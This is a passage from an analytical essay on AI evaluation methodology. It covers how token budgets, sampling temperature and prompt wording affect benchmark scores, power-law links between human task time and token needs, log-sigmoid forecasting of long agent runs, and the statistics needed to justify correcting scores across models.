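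Model E's result is even weaker evidence about stronger models. Seah and colleagues conclude that both models reached diminishing returns before 1 million tokens, but AISI found that newer models' success on its own cyber tasks kept rising up to 50 million tokens. An evaluator who applied Model E's result to one of those newer models would have missed most of that model's capability.

Temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, also affected the two models differently. Model E's performance fell significantly at higher temperatures, but Model F's did not. Seah and colleagues suspect the cause was other sampling settings, which limited Model F to its more likely words and left Model E unrestricted. If so, a temperature of 1.0 was not the same protocol for both models.

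Removing the Python tool had no significant effect on success rates, but it raised Model F's token use on Intercode by 372 million over 790 runs, or about 470,000 tokens per run. The increase fits within a limit of 2.5 million tokens, but with a limit of 250,000, removing the tool would probably have lowered the score.

### Sensitivity to small changes in the prompt

In *CreditAudit*, Song and colleagues measure how much a score depends on the wording of the instructions. They wrote a set of system prompts, the standing instructions that come before a user's question. One asks for only the letter of the answer, for example, and another asks the model to check its work. All of them are reasonable instructions that a company might use. Thirteen models answered the same multiple-choice questions from three benchmarks with each prompt. If $S_{mt}$ is the average accuracy of model $m$ with prompt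 $t$, and $T$ is the number of prompts, then

$$\mu_m = \frac{S_{m1}+\cdots+S_{mT}}{T}, \qquad \sigma_m^2 = \frac{(S_{m1}-\mu_m)^2+\cdots+(S_{mT}-\mu_m)^2}{T-1}.$$

The mean $\mu_m$ measures ability, and the standard deviation $\sigma_m$ measures how much the score moves when only the prompt changes. Four of the thirteen models show the range, with all figures in percentage points:

| Model | Mean | Overall $\sigma$ | $\sigma$ on GPQA | $\sigma$ on TruthfulQA | $\sigma$ on MMLU-Pro |
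|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 70.8 | 0.63 | 1.91 | 2.72 | 1.49 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.1 | 0.72 | 2.67 | 1.51 | 1.25 |
| GLM-4.5 | 66.8 | 1.51 | 3.77 | 3.45 | 3.84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 67.3 | 2.63 | 5.78 | 2.81 | 11.07 |

GLM-4.5 and Flash-Lite have nearly the same mean, but Flash-Lite's score varies almost twice as much. Song and colleagues turn $\sigma$ into credit grades from AAA to BBB, one for each quartile of the models tested, so adding models to the comparison can change an existing model's grade.

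Averaged over all the models, scores were nearly the same with every prompt, so an evaluator can't correct for the choice of prompt by adding a fixed number of points.

The effect of a prompt doesn't seem to carry over between benchmarks either, even for the same model. If a prompt that helped a model on one benchmark also helped it on the other two, the overall $\sigma$ would equal the average of the three benchmark values, which is 3.0 points across the thirteen models. If the effects were unrelated, it would be about 1.8. The overall $\sigma$ actually averages 1.6.

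Random noise would also produce unrelated effects. Song and colleagues collected one answer per question and prompt, so $\sigma$ includes the variation you would see if a model answered the same prompt twice. Repeating a single prompt several times would show how much of $\sigma$ is noise. Song and colleagues also tested only multiple-choice questions, and they expect that small differences could add up in an agent that makes many decisions in a row.

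### Human time as a guide to token needs

If evaluators knew how many tokens a task requires, they could set a budget for each task instead of one cap for all. In its July 2026 briefing, AISI reports a pattern that might help. For each of 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own cyber tasks, it found the fewest tokens that any agent had used to solve the task, and compared this with the time a skilled human needs. The result is roughly a power law,

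$$N_{\min}(t) = A\,t^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha \approx 0.7 \text{ to } 1.0,$$

where $t$ is human time and $A$ is a constant. Doubling the human time therefore multiplies the minimum tokens by between 1.6 and 2.

AISI adds a rough guide, in which a one-minute task costs thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week's work billions. This rises much faster than the fitted exponent. The Last Ones, AISI's simulated network attack, provides a check. A human expert would need about 20 hours for it, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. Working from that one point gives:

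| Human time | Tokens if $\alpha = 0.7$ | Tokens if $\alpha = 1.0$ | AISI's rough guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 210,000 | 25,000 | thousands |
| 1 hour | 3.7 million | 1.5 million | millions |
| 40 hours | 49 million | 60 million | billions |

The guide may describe typical runs rather than the cheapest ones. As of July, AISI had not yet published its technical paper on decomposing the curves, and the briefing gives no details of the fit.

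The data also leave out the long tasks that need the most tokens, because a task that needs more than the evaluator allowed never appears as solved. This probably makes the exponent too low. The minimum falls as more agents try a task, because one of them may find a shortcut.

Evaluators could also misuse the law to predict how much a larger budget will raise a score. With 20 times the tokens, the longest task that fits the budget becomes 20 times as long if $\alpha = 1$, and about 70 times as long if $\alpha = 0.7$. But when AISI raised its cap 20-fold, from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the 80% time horizons it measured grew only six- or sevenfold. An agent with enough tokens for a task may still be unable to do it. The Alignment Forum post *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* makes this distinction. Its author guesses that in some fields where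 results are easy to check, eight times the compute might double the time horizon. At that rate, a 20-fold budget would make the horizon only about 2.7 times as long.

No single exponent describes how even one model's time horizon grows with compute. In a reply to the post, Ord estimates by eye that the horizon at first grows faster than compute, in some cases as its fifth power, before the returns become poor. He had also expected OpenAI's o3 to beat the earlier o1 at every level of compute, but their curves don't show this.

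Individual tasks also vary widely around the trend. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) reports a rank correlation of only 0.32 (Kendall's τ) between experts' difficulty ratings and agents' token use on 500 SWE-bench tasks. About 7% of the tasks that experts rated at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour. Most of these tasks take a person from a few minutes to a few hours. Over a range that narrow, differences between individual tasks can easily hide a trend that is clear between a one-minute task and a one-day task.

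The relation also changes with the kind of work and the model. *Think Fast* (2026), which studies how well models do without written reasoning, finds that a tenfold longer time horizon goes with about 15 times as many reasoning tokens. That corresponds to an exponent of about 1.2, above AISI's range, although the two studies count different tokens. In *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), a test of circuit design, GPT models did more work on larger circuits, while several open-weight models already took a long time on small ones. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.75 with an average of 11.2 million tokens per task, and GLM-5.3 scored 0.48 with 34.5 million. A token budget based on Astra's runs would have cut off many of GLM's.

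MIRI finds that a model trained with a tenth of the compute can make up the difference with roughly 25 times as much compute at test time. But this rate is an average, and it varies by task, since larger models gain more per token on long, hard tasks and smaller models gain more per token on easy ones.

Corrections for a model's age have the same problem. A rule that newer models gain more from compute would be wrong for some of the 10–30% of tasks where AISI found that they did worse than their predecessors. It isn't clear how many of these declines are real, because AISI's briefing doesn't specify how large a drop counts as a decline. If two equally good models each have an 80% chance of solving a task and try it five times, the newer one will score lower by chance on about a third of such tasks.

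### Forecasting long runs from short ones

AISI is working on ways to forecast high-budget scores from cheaper runs. The most promising result comes from *EdgeBench* (2026), a benchmark by ByteDance's Seed team. Its 134 tasks range from large software projects to formal proofs, and took human experts an average of 57 hours. Agents work on each task for at least 12 hours and can submit their work for feedback during that time. Five models made three runs per task, and the team tracked the best score so far.

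Averaged over all the tasks, each model's score closely followed an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of time, which the team calls *log-sigmoid*:

$$S(t) = \frac{S_{\max}}{1 + (t_{\text{mid}}/t)^{\beta}}.$$

Here $S_{\max}$ is the ceiling, $t_{\text{mid}}$ is the time at which the model reaches half of it, and $\beta$ sets how steep the rise is. The team derives the curve by assuming that each part of a task an agent completes helps it with the remaining parts. Progress then depends both on the share $x$ already earned and on the share still available:

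$$\frac{dx}{d\ln t} = \beta\,x(1-x).$$

Solving this equation gives the curve above. When the team fitted the curve to only the first 6.5 hours of the 12-hour runs, the forecasts for the remaining hours had a typical error below one point for all five models. The curve also fitted runs of 28 and 72 hours, though these covered fewer tasks and models.

These forecasts were fairly easy, however. The models gained only 2.0 to 4.5 points between hours 6 and 12, so a forecast of no change would have missed by at most 4.5 points. The forecasts also covered less than one doubling of time, whereas going from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens takes more than four doublings.

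Other S-shaped curves fitted EdgeBench almost as well as the log-sigmoid. The average error was 0.390 points for the log-sigmoid and 0.404 for a Weibull curve. The choice of curve matters little over a short range but a lot for the ceiling. GLM-5.1 scored 26.0 after two hours and 37.4 after twelve, and both curves can match all six of its published scores to within 0.2 points. The log-sigmoid then predicts about 51 points after 120 hours and a ceiling of 66, while the Weibull curve predicts about 48 points and a ceiling of 50.

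Forecasts from the start of a curve are much less reliable. When $t$ is far below $t_{\text{mid}}$, the formula reduces to

$$S(t) \approx \frac{S_{\max}}{t_{\text{mid}}^{\beta}}\,t^{\beta},$$

so the data determine only the ratio of the ceiling to $t_{\text{mid}}^{\beta}$. Two invented models with $\beta = 1$ show what this means:

| Hours | Ceiling 40, midpoint 10 hours | Ceiling 80, midpoint 21 hours |
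|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| 100 | 36 | 66 |

An evaluator who stopped after an hour couldn't tell these models apart, and would find only a tiny difference after two.

A good fit to the average is also little help in predicting a single task. In one EdgeBench run, a GPT-5.5 agent had to reproduce the analysis of a gravitational-wave signal. Its best score rose from 42.8 to 67.0 in uneven jumps, and the largest came between the fourth and fifth hours, when it improved its estimate of the source's motion. A forecast from the first four hours could not have predicted this jump. The average over 134 tasks is smooth because the jumps happen at different times. According to the EdgeBench team, the law can fail when a task has strong bottlenecks, such as a step that must succeed before the others can begin. The Last Ones may be such a task, because the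 agent works through its 32 steps in order.

The shape of the curve may carry over to a new model, but its three parameters don't, so the evaluator still has to run the model for long enough to fit them. Stopping at 6.5 hours instead of 12 saves a little under half of the running time.

A larger budget can reverse the effect of a protocol. In *Interaction Scaling* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 attempted 15 hard programming tasks in two ways. With 1,000 tokens, taking the best of several independent answers solved 80.0% of them, and revising one answer after feedback solved 57.8%. With 5,000 tokens, the best of several answers solved 77.8% and revision solved 93.3%. The 22-point gap at 1,000 tokens is only about three tasks, but a correction based on it would have the wrong sign at 5,000. EdgeBench found a similar advantage for continuous work on 17 tasks, where one 12-hour run by Claude Opus 4.8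 scored 43.0 and the best of six two-hour runs scored 36.1. *When Agents Slow Down* found that the budget at which returns begin to decline differs between benchmarks.

AISI is also trying to define a *minimum informative budget* by checking whether the set of tasks a model can solve has stopped growing as compute rises. This is better than counting how many runs hit the limit, which would have suggested that Model E needed far more tokens. But an evaluator has to run a model past this budget to find it, so the method saves money only if the result also holds for the next model. MIRI finds that the largest useful budget grows from one generation to the next, so AISI would need to check the budget again on each new generation, perhaps on a small set of hard tasks.

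### What would justify a correction

An evaluator who wants to correct scores has to know how much the effect varies, as well as its average. This requires an *interaction test*, in which several models attempt several kinds of task at several budgets. Let $g_{mi}$ be the gain of model $m$ on benchmark $i$ when the budget rises from one fixed level to another. It splits into

$$g_{mi} = \bar g + u_m + v_i + w_{mi},$$

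where $\bar g$ is the average gain, $u_m$ and $v_i$ are the departures that belong to the model and the benchmark, and $w_{mi}$ is the part that arises only from their combination. Adding $\bar g$ to other scores is safe only if the other three terms are small. Repeating the test between other pairs of budgets would show whether $\bar g$ itself changes.

Suppose an evaluator has measured the gain for $k$ models on one benchmark, and the gains have a standard deviation of $s$. If they follow a normal distribution, the gain of one new model should lie, 95% of the time, within

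$$\bar g \pm t_{k-1}\, s\,\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{k}},$$

where $t_{k-1}$ is the usual multiplier for a small sample. For the FrontierMath gain of 11.7 ± 11.0 points that McFadyen and colleagues found across six models, the multiplier is 2.57 and the interval is 11.7 ± 30.5, if the spread they report is a standard deviation. A cumulative curve can't fall, so the new model's gain could be anywhere from 0 to about 42 points. Adding 11.7 to its score would give a false sense of precision.

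Even with hundreds of models, the interval would still be about ±22 points, because it reflects real differences between models. It would shrink only if the evaluator could predict a model's gain from something easy to measure, such as its results at small budgets, and confirmed the prediction on models not used to develop it.

*Done, But Still Working* (2026) shows how to check whether a protocol effect carries over. It studies rules for stopping a coding agent once its work is probably finished. The researchers designed the rules on 712 recorded runs, then tested them on new tasks and on code repositories the agent had never worked in. They also preregistered their tests and repeated them on 386 new runs, where a rule cut costs by 22.8% and lowered the success rate by 1.0 point.

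That test covered new tasks but only one model with one scaffold, and the same work suggests that the result wouldn't transfer to others. Stopping as soon as the agent's own tests pass could save 57% of the cost for one model in one scaffold, 25% for the same model in another, and at most 5% for models whose tests rarely pass. *BAGEN* found similar differences between models when it stopped runs that the model judged hopeless. This saved 28% of the tokens on failed runs for Claude Opus and 64% for GPT-5.2, but wrongly stopped 2.2% and 6.6% of runs, respectively.

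Evaluators therefore need to report a correction's error separately for each model. *EarlyEval* (2026), a method for predicting an agent's result before its run ends, includes such a measure, the signed difference between an agent's predicted and actual success rates. A method with no error on average could still overestimate one agent's success rate by 3 percentage points and underestimate another's by 3, which is enough to reverse a close ranking.

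The experiments needn't cost much more than current practice. Evaluators who already publish curves for several models on several benchmarks have most of the data, and could collect the rest with runs saved by cutting unnecessary repeats. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), the paper behind AISI's optstop tool, recommends moving runs from settled combinations of model and task to uncertain ones, which for a correction would be those on which models' gains differ most. Evaluators should also register the correction in advance, along with the models and tasks that will test it, using a template such as the one in *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues). Otherwise, for almost any correction, it is easy to find a group of models afterwards on which it works.
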